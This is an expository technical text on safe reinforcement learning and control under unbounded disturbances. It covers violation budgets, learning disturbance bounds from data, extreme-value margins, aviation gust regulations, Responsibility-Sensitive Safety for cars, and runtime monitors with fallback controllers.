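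A designer can also choose which condition to relax first. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes a filter that adds slack to the requirement to make progress towards the goal, so the machine gives up progress first when that requirement conflicts with another constraint.

### A budget for violations

The most common approach in reinforcement learning limits the average cost of violations. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected sum of costs, usually discounted, at or below a limit d. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the standard training method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The algorithm raises λ when the expected sum exceeds d and lowers it when the sum is below d.

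Setting the budget to zero might seem to turn this into a hard constraint. Let the cost be 1 for every step that the system spends outside the safe set and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted cost is then the sum of

(discount factor)^k × P(x(k) is outside the safe set)

over all steps k. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every probability is zero. But under fresh unbounded noise, the chance of landing outside a bounded safe set is at least 1 − q at every step, where q is the best possible one-step survival probability. No policy meets a zero budget, so every workable budget allows some violations.

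The same argument gives a minimum budget of 99(1 − q) when the discount factor is 0.99. For a cart whose motor can return it to the line every second, this minimum is about 0.00006 under the Gaussian wind and 0.32 under the Student-t wind, even though the two winds have the same variance. A budget of 0.1 therefore leaves plenty of room for the task under the Gaussian wind, but no policy can meet it under the Student-t wind. Kushwaha and colleagues' survey, like most of the theory, assumes that some policy meets the budget.

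If no policy can keep the cost within the budget, the training method gives no warning. The measured cost stays above the budget, so λ keeps rising until the reward hardly matters, and training pushes the policy to keep the cart on the line and do nothing else.

Even a policy that meets its budget can have large individual violations. A policy that goes 1 cm over the limit once in every run has the same average overshoot as one that goes 1 m over in one run out of a hundred. Kushwaha and colleagues list one remedy, conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen percentage of runs with the highest costs. For the worst 1% of runs, it is 1 cm under the first policy and 1 m under the second. However, estimating it requires data on rare runs, so the tail of the noise matters again.

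### Limits that forgive a crossing and limits that do not

All these methods suit constraints that a system can violate and then satisfy again with little damage. A motor that runs two degrees too hot for a few seconds loses a little of its service life, and a delivery robot that briefly exceeds its speed limit can slow down. The harm in such cases depends on how far and for how long the system exceeds the limit, and input-to-state safety controls both.

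Exceeding other limits even once can do serious harm. Kushwaha and colleagues note that too much torque can permanently damage a robot arm, and too much pressure can cause an explosion in a chemical plant. The mathematics also fails in such cases, because the decay of a breach depends on a controller that still works outside the safe set, and a drone that has hit a wall no longer obeys the equations of flight. If a failure ends the run and costs 1, the expected cost is the probability of failure, apart from discounting. Limiting the average harm then means bounding that probability, so the designer still needs to know the tail of the disturbance distribution.

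Defenders of the approach can reply that the designer chooses where to put the constraint. If a wall is 1.5 m from the line, the constraint can stay at 1 m, which leaves a half-metre buffer for violations. This does bring back an assumed bound, since the cart is certain not to hit the wall only if steady pushes stay within 5 cm. But the buffer can also absorb a single 30 cm gust at the edge if earlier pushes have not used up too much of it, and a proof that allows only 5 cm pushes does not cover that gust. The drawback is that the cart cannot use that half metre of track in normal operation.

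Supporters of limiting harm can also reply that irreversible failures differ in severity. A car has a twenty-fifth as much kinetic energy at 10 km/h as at 50 km/h, so braking is worthwhile even after the guarantee has failed and a collision is unavoidable. A filter will brake to reduce the harm only if its barrier function or penalty includes the speed of impact. If it measures only the distance to the obstacle, it may swerve to gain a few centimetres and hit the obstacle at a higher speed.

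## Whether a disturbance bound can be learned from data

Some engineers assume a bound on disturbances, while others accept a probability of failure. They disagree first about where a bound could come from. A learning system also records the disturbances it encounters, so its designer could run it for a while and use the largest one recorded as the bound.

### The largest push so far

Suppose the designer has logged n pushes on the cart and the cart will meet m more. Assume that the pushes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of all n + m is equally likely. Independent pushes from one fixed distribution have this property. If no two pushes have the same size, the largest of them all is equally likely to occupy any position. A future push beats the record exactly when that largest push is among the last m, so

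P(some future push exceeds the record) = m/(n + m)

The formula does not depend on the shape of the distribution. After a year of logging, the next year of use has a 50% chance of producing a disturbance larger than any in the log. If 100 machines run for that year, m is 100 times n, and the chance that at least one of them meets a larger disturbance is 100/101, or about 99%. Reducing the chance to 1% for one machine over one year would take 99 years of logging.

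The formula also holds for pushes that have a limit, but in that case a push that exceeds the record does no harm. If the pushes are spread evenly up to 30 cm and the cart takes one reading per second, the record after a year is typically about 10 nanometres below the limit. Under the Gaussian wind with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the typical record after a year is 1.1 m, and half of the pushes that exceed it do so by less than 2.4 cm. Under the Student-t wind with the same standard deviation, the typical record is about 47 m, and half of the pushes that exceed it do so by more than 12 m.

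How much a safety margin helps therefore depends on the tail of the distribution. If the designer sets the bound at 1.5 times the largest recorded push, the chance that a push exceeds it in the following year drops from 50% to less than one in a million under the Gaussian wind. Under the Student-t wind, the tail probability falls as the inverse cube of the distance, so each future push becomes about 3.4 times less likely to exceed the bound. This has the same effect as dividing m by 3.4, and the chance drops only from 50% to 23%.

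### When a push exceeds the bound

With the cart's 0.5 m motor, the designer cannot choose a disturbance bound above 0.5 m, regardless of the logged data. A stronger motor would allow a larger bound.

| Assumed bound | Gaussian wind exceeds it about every | Student-t wind exceeds it about every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 80 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 0.8 m (four standard deviations) | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
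| 1.0 m | 20 days | 5 minutes |

Each push above the bound voids the proof, but it doesn't necessarily take the cart off its track. A 0.6 m push is harmless if it points towards the line, or if the controller was aiming at the line when the push came. With a bound of 0.5 m, the whole track is a robust invariant set, so the guarantee applies again if the cart is still on the track after the push. Under the Gaussian wind, a controller that always heads for the line keeps the cart on its track for about 17 days on average, during which about 18,000 pushes exceed the bound.

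Such luck is much less likely with a safety filter. The filter lets the learned policy aim up to 0.5 m from the line, and at that distance any outward push above the bound takes the cart off the track. With the same wind, motor and assumed bound as before, a policy that always aims that far to the right lasts less than three minutes on average.

### Averages settle, maxima do not

A designer can quickly learn some properties of unbounded noise from data, such as its average. After 10,000 readings of the Gaussian wind, the designer knows its average push to within about 2 mm, but there is still an even chance that the next 10,000 readings will include a stronger push than any before. Fitting a model mostly involves estimating averages, so unbounded noise affects the fit little if the tail is thin.

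*Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller can learn the unknown matrices A and B of a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) when the control input u is limited and the noise w is unbounded. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning its tail is at least as thin as that of some bell curve. The controller starts from arbitrary estimates of A and B, refits them by least squares after every step, and adds small random inputs to keep the data informative. After an initial period, the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, with high probability. The noise helps because it moves the system around, which reveals how the system responds. The proof requires a known minimum for the noise variance, but no maximum for the size of a disturbance.

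The theorem constrains the control inputs but not the state. It shows that at each time after some point, the state is probably within a certain distance of the target. This probability applies to each time separately, so the risks add up over a long run, as with any per-step guarantee. The theorem also requires the norm of A to be at most 1, so that the state cannot grow without a control input or disturbance. The cart meets this condition, but a cart with momentum does not, because its matrix has a norm of about 1.6 for one-second steps.

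### Bounds on model error

Model error can be easier to learn than wind because part of it, such as the underestimated drag in fast flight, is a fixed function of the state. The usual tool for learning such a function with error bars is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown function as a random one whose values at nearby states are similar, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Given measurements, the Gaussian process returns an estimate for every state and a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from them. Two standard deviations either side of the estimate give a bound that varies with the state.

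According to Schoellig and colleagues, the method needs a prior mean, a kernel and a model of independent Gaussian noise beforehand. Another version of the theory treats the function as fixed but unknown, and requires sub-Gaussian noise and an upper limit on the function's complexity, as measured by the kernel. A function can always have a narrow spike between two measured states, so no finite data set can confirm that limit, and the designer instead rules out the spike by choosing the kernel.

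The error bars also cover only the error in the learned function. More data shrinks them towards zero but doesn't make the gusts any smaller. A hard guarantee needs a bound on the model error and the gusts combined.

Even some methods that learn a lot from data therefore assume part of the bound. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares, 2026) computes a safe controller directly from recorded inputs and states, without knowing the system's matrices, but assumes a known limit on the size of the disturbance. *SHIELD* (2025) learns the distribution of disturbances on humanoid robots, but its bound on the risk assumes limits on the variance of the barrier value h and on how far h can stray from its expected value in one step.

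### Bounds calibrated on past runs

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the tail. Given n logged values and a permitted failure rate ε, it sorts the values in ascending order and takes the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the bound. If the next value is exchangeable with the logged ones, it exceeds this bound with probability at most ε. With 99 values and a rate of 1%, the rank is 99, so the bound is the largest logged value. The 1% rate agrees with m/(n + m) for m = 1. For a lower rate with the same data, the rank is above 99 and the method gives no finite bound.

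A designer can also record only the largest push of each flight and calibrate on these maxima. After 99 flights, a robust controller built to withstand the largest push recorded keeps the next flight safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the shape of the disturbance distribution's tail and however the gusts within a flight depend on one another. The controller is still proven safe in the worst case for pushes up to that size, but the overall guarantee is now a bound on the probability of failure. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.01% per flight, the designer needs 9,999 flights, or 139 days in the air at twenty minutes per flight.

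This approach can also be too conservative. Suppose the cart runs for an hour at a time in the Gaussian wind. The largest push in 99 logged hours is typically about 0.94 m, almost twice the 0.5 m that the motor can correct. Worst-case design must allow for a push that large every second, so no robust controller exists for that bound. Yet the simple rule of heading for the line gives an exit probability of only 0.24% per hour, well below the 1% target.

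The 1% is also an average over all the logs the designer might have collected, including unusually calm ones that give too small a bound. Scenario methods account for that risk with a confidence level. If the bound is the largest disturbance in n flights, its true failure rate is above ε only if all n flights stayed below the level that a share ε of flights exceed. The probability of that is (1 − ε)^n, so for a failure rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence, the designer needs 459 flights instead of 99.

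Researchers have begun to build such estimates into safety filters. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) limits the exit probability over a fixed number of steps using only quantiles of the disturbance (the levels that given shares of disturbances stay below). It also extends the method to distributions estimated from data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies Hamilton-Jacobi safety filtering to a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. An adversary perturbs the predictions within a set calibrated from data. Earlier methods of this kind also trained an adversary, but the designer chose the set.

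### Extrapolating the tail

A designer who can't wait for 9,999 flights can try to infer the rare pushes from the moderately large ones. Ye and Tang (2026), in *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, argue that scenario methods perform badly on heavy tails because any finite sample contains too few rare events. They also object that conformal guarantees don't account for rare events that arrive in clusters. They instead use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

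They assume independent disturbances whose tail falls roughly as a power of the distance, so that the probability of exceeding x behaves like x^(−α) for large x. The number α is the tail index, which is 3 for the Student-t wind. To estimate it, they choose a high threshold, keep the disturbances above it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. That is a two-parameter family which approximates the tail of such distributions well above a high enough threshold. The level that a disturbance exceeds with probability ε is then about

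(S/ε)^(1/α)

where S measures the scale of the tail. The result can lie far beyond the largest recorded disturbance.

For pushes to one side under the Student-t wind, S is about 0.0017 with distances in metres. The formula gives 2.57 m for a 0.01% risk per step, and the exact figure is 2.56 m. It is less accurate for a 1% risk, giving 0.55 m instead of 0.52 m, because it becomes exact only as the risk goes to zero.

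These figures use the true α, which the designer has to estimate. At one reading per second, the cart takes about 80 minutes to record 100 pushes of more than 0.4 m to one side. Standard large-sample formulas give a standard error of about 0.7 m for the 0.01% level estimated from those 100 pushes, and the track extends only 1 m either side of the line. More data reduce this error, but only if pushes larger than any recorded follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the log contains gusts but no collisions, the fitted tail describes only gusts. Ye and Tang suggest a partial check. If the estimate of α diverges or doesn't settle, the tail is probably light and the designer should use methods meant for light tails.

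Ye and Tang also prove that a linear feedback controller can change the scale of the tail but never the tail index α, so no such controller can make the system's behaviour light-tailed when the disturbance is heavy-tailed. Large excursions come in clusters even when the disturbances are independent, because the system needs several steps to recover from a huge one. They therefore add a correction that limits the risk of a whole cluster of excursions.

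Compared with margins based on a Gaussian tail, their margins cut the rate of constraint violations in simulation by a factor of about 6 for two chemical reactors in series and about 10 for a wheeled robot passing an obstacle. The correction for clusters reduced the rate by a further factor of 8 for the reactors but only 1.1 for the robot. The simulated disturbances followed a Student-t distribution, so the tail assumption was guaranteed to hold.

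### Measuring the disturbance as it happens

A controller can also estimate the current disturbance instead of relying on logged data. A disturbance observer compares the motion the model predicted with the motion the sensors recorded, and attributes the difference to the disturbance. The safety filter then corrects for this estimate and needs a margin only for the estimate's error.

Suppose a wind moves the cart at a speed that changes by at most 0.5 m/s each second, and the observer updates every 0.02 seconds. The estimate is then off by at most 2 cm/s, even if the wind is strong. But the method increases the error when the noise is independent at each step. If the controller subtracts the last push of the Gaussian wind from the next one, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 m, compared with 0.2 m if it does nothing.

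*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2023) assumes that the disturbance is a function of the state, with known limits on how steeply it changes and on its size at one reference state. On a bounded set of states, these two limits already imply a bound on the disturbance. The disturbance observer replaces that wide bound with a much narrower one around its current estimate. The estimation error approaches zero as the observer updates faster, but hardware and sensor noise limit how small it can get.

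In simulations of a wheeled robot and a drone that flies in a vertical plane, Cheng and colleagues' filter had fewer safety violations than one based on a Gaussian process. The wheeled robot's policy converged within 60 training episodes, compared with at least 90 with the Gaussian process. The filter is not overly cautious at the start of training because the observer does not have to learn a model first. Cheng and colleagues find their theoretical error bound quite conservative and suggest replacing it in practice with a tighter one found by simulation. That would make exploration easier, but the guarantee would then depend on whether the simulated disturbances were representative.

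### A drone that checks its own bound

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combine a learned bound with a test of whether it still holds. They start from the trade-off that a wider bound is more likely to be true but leaves less freedom to explore and can make the invariant set empty.

One approach treats the disturbance as a fixed, unknown function of the state and models it with a Gaussian process. At each state, the bound is the interval that contains the disturbance with a chosen probability, which was 95% in the experiments. The Gaussian distribution has unbounded support, but the interval is compact, so the Hamilton-Jacobi game can be solved for it. The learned policy has full control inside the resulting safe region, and a safety controller takes over at the edge.

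The game's value V is zero at the edge of the safe region and rises towards the interior. One of their results is that every set of states with V at or above some level is also invariant. The drone has to cross every contour of V between it and the edge to leave the safe region, so the safety controller can protect it if the disturbance bound is correct along just one of those contours. They also show that if the bound holds at a state with probability q, the controller keeps V from falling there with probability at least q. The true probability is usually higher, because some disturbances outside the bound push the drone in a harmless direction.

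Recomputing the safe region takes seconds or minutes, and the drone has to keep flying in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues therefore compare each new measurement with the current bound. Suppose the bound at some state runs from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s², and new measurements move the estimated disturbance there from 0 to 1.5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the bound contains the disturbance falls from 95% to 82%. If this probability drops below the designer's threshold, the safety controller takes over, even when the drone is well inside the safe region.

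Testing a whole contour of V at once would support a guarantee for all future time. But the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 points together, so the experiments tested the bound only at the drone's current state. They describe this version as a useful heuristic that does not ensure safety globally.

Small quadrotors using the method learned to follow a changing target altitude between the floor and a limit of 2.8 m. In one flight, the policy started with all its weights at zero and the drone fell. The safety controller, which used a fixed disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the policy could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed its target. The drone never crashed, but the constant interventions slowed learning at first because the policy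 learned little while it was not in control.

In a second flight, the drone replaced the fixed bound with one learned from its first ten seconds of data. This bound was too tight, so the measured disturbances kept approaching its limits and the test repeatedly triggered the safety controller, which kept the drone away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the drone computed a new safe region, smaller than the second but larger than the first. It then followed its target again, and the test did not trigger the safety controller again.

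In the third experiment, the researchers switched on a fan after 45 seconds, a disturbance the drone had not encountered before. A lighter drone with a bound of ±2 m/s² hit the ground repeatedly without the test, but when the test was running, it detected the mismatch near the floor and the drone stayed out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. Learning a bound in advance would have failed here, because no earlier data could have predicted the fan. However, the conditions suited the test, because the fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended and the drone could escape by climbing. Such a test could not react in time to a blow that knocks a drone into the floor within one control step.

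Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, adapt the bound faster. They flew a small Crazyflie drone through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air thrown back by the walls disturbs its flight. A simple regression model uses the last few states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbances over the next few steps. The bound is the predicted mean plus or minus three standard deviations. The system checks each action by computing the states the drone might reach, using shapes that are quick to calculate with. If an action fails the check, a conventional controller replaces it.

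Over five flights with each method, 63.1% of the policy's actions inside the canyon passed under the adaptive bound, compared with 24.99% under a fixed worst-case bound, so the policy got far more practice. These percentages don't measure safety, because any reduction in the bound lets more actions pass. Even if the predicted standard deviation is exactly right and the disturbance is Gaussian, 0.27% of readings on each axis fall outside three standard deviations. At the drone's 50 steps per second, that is about one every seven seconds on each axis. Hadjiloizou and colleagues state that the method doesn't cover abrupt disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone.

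### Old logs and new policies

The formula m/(n + m) and the calibrated bounds assume that future disturbances are exchangeable with logged ones. If wind is the only disturbance, whether this holds depends on the weather. If the disturbance includes model error, it also depends on the policy, because the policy determines which states the machine visits.

Suppose the middle of the cart's track is sheltered, so pushes never exceed 0.2 m there, but they can reach 0.6 m near the ends. A cautious policy keeps the cart in the middle for a year and logs nothing above 0.2 m. With 0.2 m as the bound, the recursion certifies the whole track, and the filter lets the next policy aim as far as 0.8 m from the line. The first strong gust there can throw the cart off. Another year of the same driving wouldn't have helped. A Gaussian process does better in this example because its error bars widen where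 it has no data, but how fast they widen depends on the kernel.

Training can increase the mismatch more than a random change of policy would. An algorithm that maximizes reward inside a learned model favours states where the model overestimates the reward, so the new policy is likely to meet larger model errors than those in the log. The canyon flights hardly tested this problem, because Hadjiloizou and colleagues trained their policy to imitate the backup controller and the drone followed the same straight path each time.

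Other people and machines also react to the policy. If an automated car always gives way, drivers may learn to cut in front of it, and a log from the weeks before they learned this will contain fewer cut-ins than the car later faces. A new policy that gives way less often changes their behaviour again. For conditions that drift slowly, Fisac and colleagues propose treating time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. This makes the error bars wider, because the estimate is effectively based on fewer data.

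A designer can instead change the policy in small steps and collect new data after each one before letting the machine closer to its limits. This keeps the log relevant but short. If a machine runs around the clock and the designer retrains its policy every midnight, then at noon it has half a day of data from its current policy, and the chance of a new record disturbance before the next retraining is one half.

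## How engineers defend a bound in deployment

Engineers can rarely justify a useful bound from a log of past disturbances alone, so they look for other support. They can appeal to a physical limit, take a number from a design standard, restrict the conditions in which the system may run, or monitor for disturbances that exceed the bound and keep a fallback ready. A system usually needs more than one of these methods because each leaves some disturbances uncovered.

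### Limits set by physics

Some disturbances are bounded because the device that causes them has a limited output. If a fault makes the cart's motor run at full power in the wrong direction, the cart moves at most 0.5 m in a second. Similarly, a battery's maximum power limits how quickly a runaway machine can gain speed.

Friction between the tyres and the road limits how hard a car can brake. The maximum deceleration is the friction coefficient times the acceleration of gravity, or about 9.8 m/s² on dry asphalt, where the coefficient is around 1. German rules for automated vehicles let a designer assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², according to IEEE's (2022) overview of its standard on such assumptions.

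Friction limits how hard a car can brake, but not how fast it can decelerate in a collision. If the car in front hits a concrete barrier at 50 km/h and crumples by half a metre, it decelerates at about 190 m/s², and the car behind has to deal with that too. No physical law gives a usable maximum for wind. A position sensor with a range of 100 m cannot be wrong by more than 100 m, but no controller can work with a margin that wide. A designer can also bound a learned model's error by clipping its predictions to what is physically possible, but the bound is then the full width of that range, which is again too wide to use.

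Even a correct physical limit can be too large to use. IEEE's overview lists published pedestrian speeds, including an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s and a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about the peak speed of the fastest sprinters. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 2.2 seconds. In that time, a walker covers 3.4 m and a sprinter 28 m. A car designed for the sprinter's speed would have to slow down for anyone standing within 28 m of its lane, so it would hardly move in a city.

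### A bound fixed by regulation

Where physics gives no usable number, a regulator can set one, as US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes do for gusts. *Gust and turbulence loads* (section 25.341 of the federal aviation regulations, eCFR text in force in August 2026) requires the designer to calculate the loads from two models of rough air.

The first model is a single gust, vertical or sideways, that rises smoothly to a peak and dies away again:

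U(s) = (U_ds/2) · (1 − cos(πs/H)), for s from 0 to 2H

Here s is how far the aircraft has flown into the gust and H is the distance at which the gust peaks. The peak speed is

U_ds = U_ref · F_g · (H/350)^(1/6)

where H is in feet, U_ref is a reference speed that depends on altitude, and F_g is a factor that rises to 1 at the aircraft's maximum operating altitude. The designer has to try enough values of H between 30 and 350 ft to find the worst one for each load. In the language of robust control, the disturbance set W is a family of gusts with one free parameter, and the designer searches it for the worst case. A gust that peaks within 30 ft needs only 66% of the speed of one that takes 350 ft.

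The second model is continuous turbulence with a prescribed spectrum, because an isolated gust cannot shake a wing repeatedly. The designer divides the root-mean-square load by the root-mean-square turbulence speed to get the ratio A, then multiplies A by a prescribed intensity U_σ. The designer then adds the result to the load in steady flight or subtracts it from that load.

| Altitude | Reference gust speed (equivalent airspeed) | Reference turbulence intensity (true airspeed) |
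|---|---|---|
| sea level | 56 ft/s (17.1 m/s) | 90 ft/s (27.4 m/s) |
| 15,000 ft | 44 ft/s (13.4 m/s) | 83 ft/s (25.3 m/s) |
| 60,000 ft | 20.86 ft/s (6.4 m/s) | 79 ft/s (24.1 m/s) |

These values apply at cruising speeds, and the rule halves them at the design dive speed, presumably because an aircraft seldom meets a severe gust at that speed. The middle column uses equivalent airspeed, which corrects for thin air, so its values fall with height even though the true gust speeds do not. At 60,000 ft, 20.86 ft/s corresponds to a true speed of about 68 ft/s.

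In the turbulence model, a regulator derives a finite bound from a random process. For strongly nonlinear aircraft, the rule prescribes turbulence with a root-mean-square speed of 0.4 U_σ, which puts the design load 2.5 standard deviations from the load in steady flight. If loads in such turbulence follow a normal distribution, they exceed the design load in one direction about 0.6% of the time. The model therefore allows loads far beyond the design load.

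The rules also require a margin above the design load, which they call the limit load. eCFR's *Loads*, the matching rule for helicopters, defines the limit load as the maximum load "to be expected in service". Section 25.303, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), sets the margin by multiplying the limit load by a factor of safety of 1.5. The section's wording dates from 1970, and it is still in the July 2026 contents list of eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards*.

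Suppose the design gust adds 1.5 g to the 1 g of level flight. The limit load is then 2.5 g, and the structure has to withstand 1.5 times that, or 3.75 g. If the added load is proportional to gust speed, a gust 1.83 times as fast as the design gust would produce 3.75 g. That speed is 4.6 standard deviations in the turbulence model. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding it in one direction is about two in a million, compared with 0.6% for the design gust. Not all of this margin is available for stronger gusts, because the factor of 1.5 also has to cover weak material and errors in the load calculation.

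The reference gust speeds are partly a matter of convention. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the edition before the latest change, the reference gust fell linearly from 44 ft/s at 15,000 ft to 26 ft/s at 50,000 ft. Extending that line to 60,000 ft gives 20.86 ft/s, which is exactly today's figure. AIN's *Part 25 Rule Harmonizes Certification to EASA Standards* (2014) reported that the change aligned the US rule with the European one and did not affect how manufacturers designed aircraft.

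Airliners have flown under rules of this kind for decades, so the convention has a track record that a newly chosen bound for a warehouse robot lacks. But the rule protects only the aircraft's structure, and an aircraft that meets it can still leave its altitude corridor in a gust. The rule covers a learned controller only where the controller changes the loads, because the designer has to include the nonlinear effects of automatic systems in the analysis.

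### Restricting where the machine runs

An operating envelope is the set of stated conditions, such as weather, speed, place and load, in which a system may run. It makes a bound easier to defend by excluding situations where the bound would fail. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a planned flight test, describes a narrow envelope. A neural network was to fly one aircraft in formation with another, only in daylight and only in scenarios planned and simulated beforehand. The analysis requires safe flight for "reasonable" speeds, turn rates and altitudes of the lead aircraft. If anything outside the foreseen conditions happens, the human pilots of both aircraft take control and end the test.

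An automated car cannot control the drivers around it, so its envelope has to include assumptions about them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules with an accompanying proof. They note that no car can rule out every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a crash if the cars around it steer into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, and it formalizes the legal duty to take reasonable care.

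Its simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The follower, at speed v_r, may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or more. The leader, at speed v_f, brakes at no more than B. The safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the follower's stopping distance in the worst case, and the last is the leader's shortest stopping distance. If the gap becomes unsafe, the follower has to respond within ρ by braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous episodes that the follower then never hits the leader.

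Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s). The follower takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more. If the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe gap is 39 m. If it can brake at up to 10 m/s², the gap grows to 50 m. With no limit on the lead car's braking, the gap is 95 m, which is what the follower would need behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming no limit would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

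Now suppose the follower assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and keeps exactly 39 m behind, but the leader brakes at 10 m/s². The proof no longer applies, and the outcome depends on margins not counted in the proof. If the follower does the worst that the rules allow, accelerating for half a second and then braking at only 6 m/s², it hits the leader at about 42 km/h. If it holds its speed for that half-second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 13 m short.

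In such cases, RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, and it also determines who was responsible. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect every driver to follow the rules at all times, and uses RSS to identify which party failed to respond properly. Assigning responsibility helps a court or an insurer but doesn't protect the passengers.

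For each of a set of common driving scenarios, IEEE standard 2846 lists the quantities for which a designer must assume a limit. When a vehicle is following another, for example, the list includes the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. When it is beside a cyclist, the list includes sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. IEEE's overview writes these limits as symbols, and a companion document from 2024 covers how to choose their values. The limits have to cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The definition does not specify how high the rate has to be.

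The IEEE working group's page, *WG*, puts errors of perception and prediction outside the standard and warns that following the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers part of that gap. It deals with unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance is inadequate. A braking limit that real drivers often exceed would be an inadequate specification. ISO 21448's guidance extends to the period after the car goes on sale, so a designer who follows it cannot treat the chosen limit as settled.

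The most important figure for a safety argument is how often drivers break such assumptions, but there seems to be no published rate. The closest evidence comes from Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), who used the IEEE method to extract limits on other road users' movements from driving scenarios. These limits do not show how often later drivers will exceed them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves explain why such a rate is hard to measure. They argue against proving a car safe by mileage, because confirming a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. A very rare violation of an assumption takes just as long to observe. But the data are easier to collect, because ordinary traffic can supply them, companies can pool them, and they stay useful after a software update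 unless the update changes how other drivers behave around the car.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A designer can check whether a bound still holds while the machine operates. If a runtime monitor detects signs that an assumption has failed, a fallback controller takes over with a simple manoeuvre such as stopping, climbing or turning back. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this approach as the most likely near-term route to certifying neural-network controllers, because nobody can yet prove enough about the networks themselves.

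The simplest monitor calculates each push from the model's prediction error, as a disturbance observer does, and checks whether the push lies in W. It can detect a push only after it has happened. Suppose the cart's filter assumes pushes of at most 0.3 m and lets the policy aim up to 0.7 m from the line. If the policy aims at that limit, an outward push of 0.35 m puts the cart 5 cm off its track before the monitor raises an alarm.

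An earlier alarm helps if the disturbance builds up gradually. Let the alarm sound at a push of size c, let pushes grow by at most r each second, and let detection and fallback together take T seconds. The fallback is in place before the pushes exceed the bound b if

c + r·T ≤ b

For example, suppose the cart has a clamp that grips the rail against any wind but takes four seconds to close. If pushes grow by at most 2 cm each second and b is 0.3 m, the alarm has to sound when pushes reach 0.22 m. The designer now assumes a limit on how fast pushes grow instead of a limit on their size. If each second's gust is independent of the last, r has no useful value and the alarm gives no warning.

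A low alarm threshold also interrupts the machine more often. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the choice of when to switch as a trade-off between safety and efficiency. Auto GCAS, which uses no machine learning, automatically pulls a fighter jet out of a dive towards the ground. It acts only after a human pilot would have reacted, so that it interferes less with the mission.

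The fallback must still be feasible when the alarm sounds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) has the planner maintain a feasible escape route at every step, such as aborting a landing and flying into open space. A monitor checks whether the perception error has left the set assumed in planning, and its alarm threshold is calibrated on recorded failures. For a permitted miss rate δ, calibration requires more than 1/δ − 1 recorded failures, so a rate of 1% requires at least 100. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if the alarm sounds constantly.

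A learned monitor can miss failures unlike those in its training data. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a neural network steers a simulated aircraft along a runway using camera images, and a second network, the monitor, predicts when the first will fail. When the monitor raises an alarm, the fallback slows the aircraft. This kept the aircraft on the runway in two cases where it ran off under the steering network alone. But yellow lines on one runway caused the steering network to fail, and the monitor did not predict those failures well because its training data contained no runway with yellow lines.

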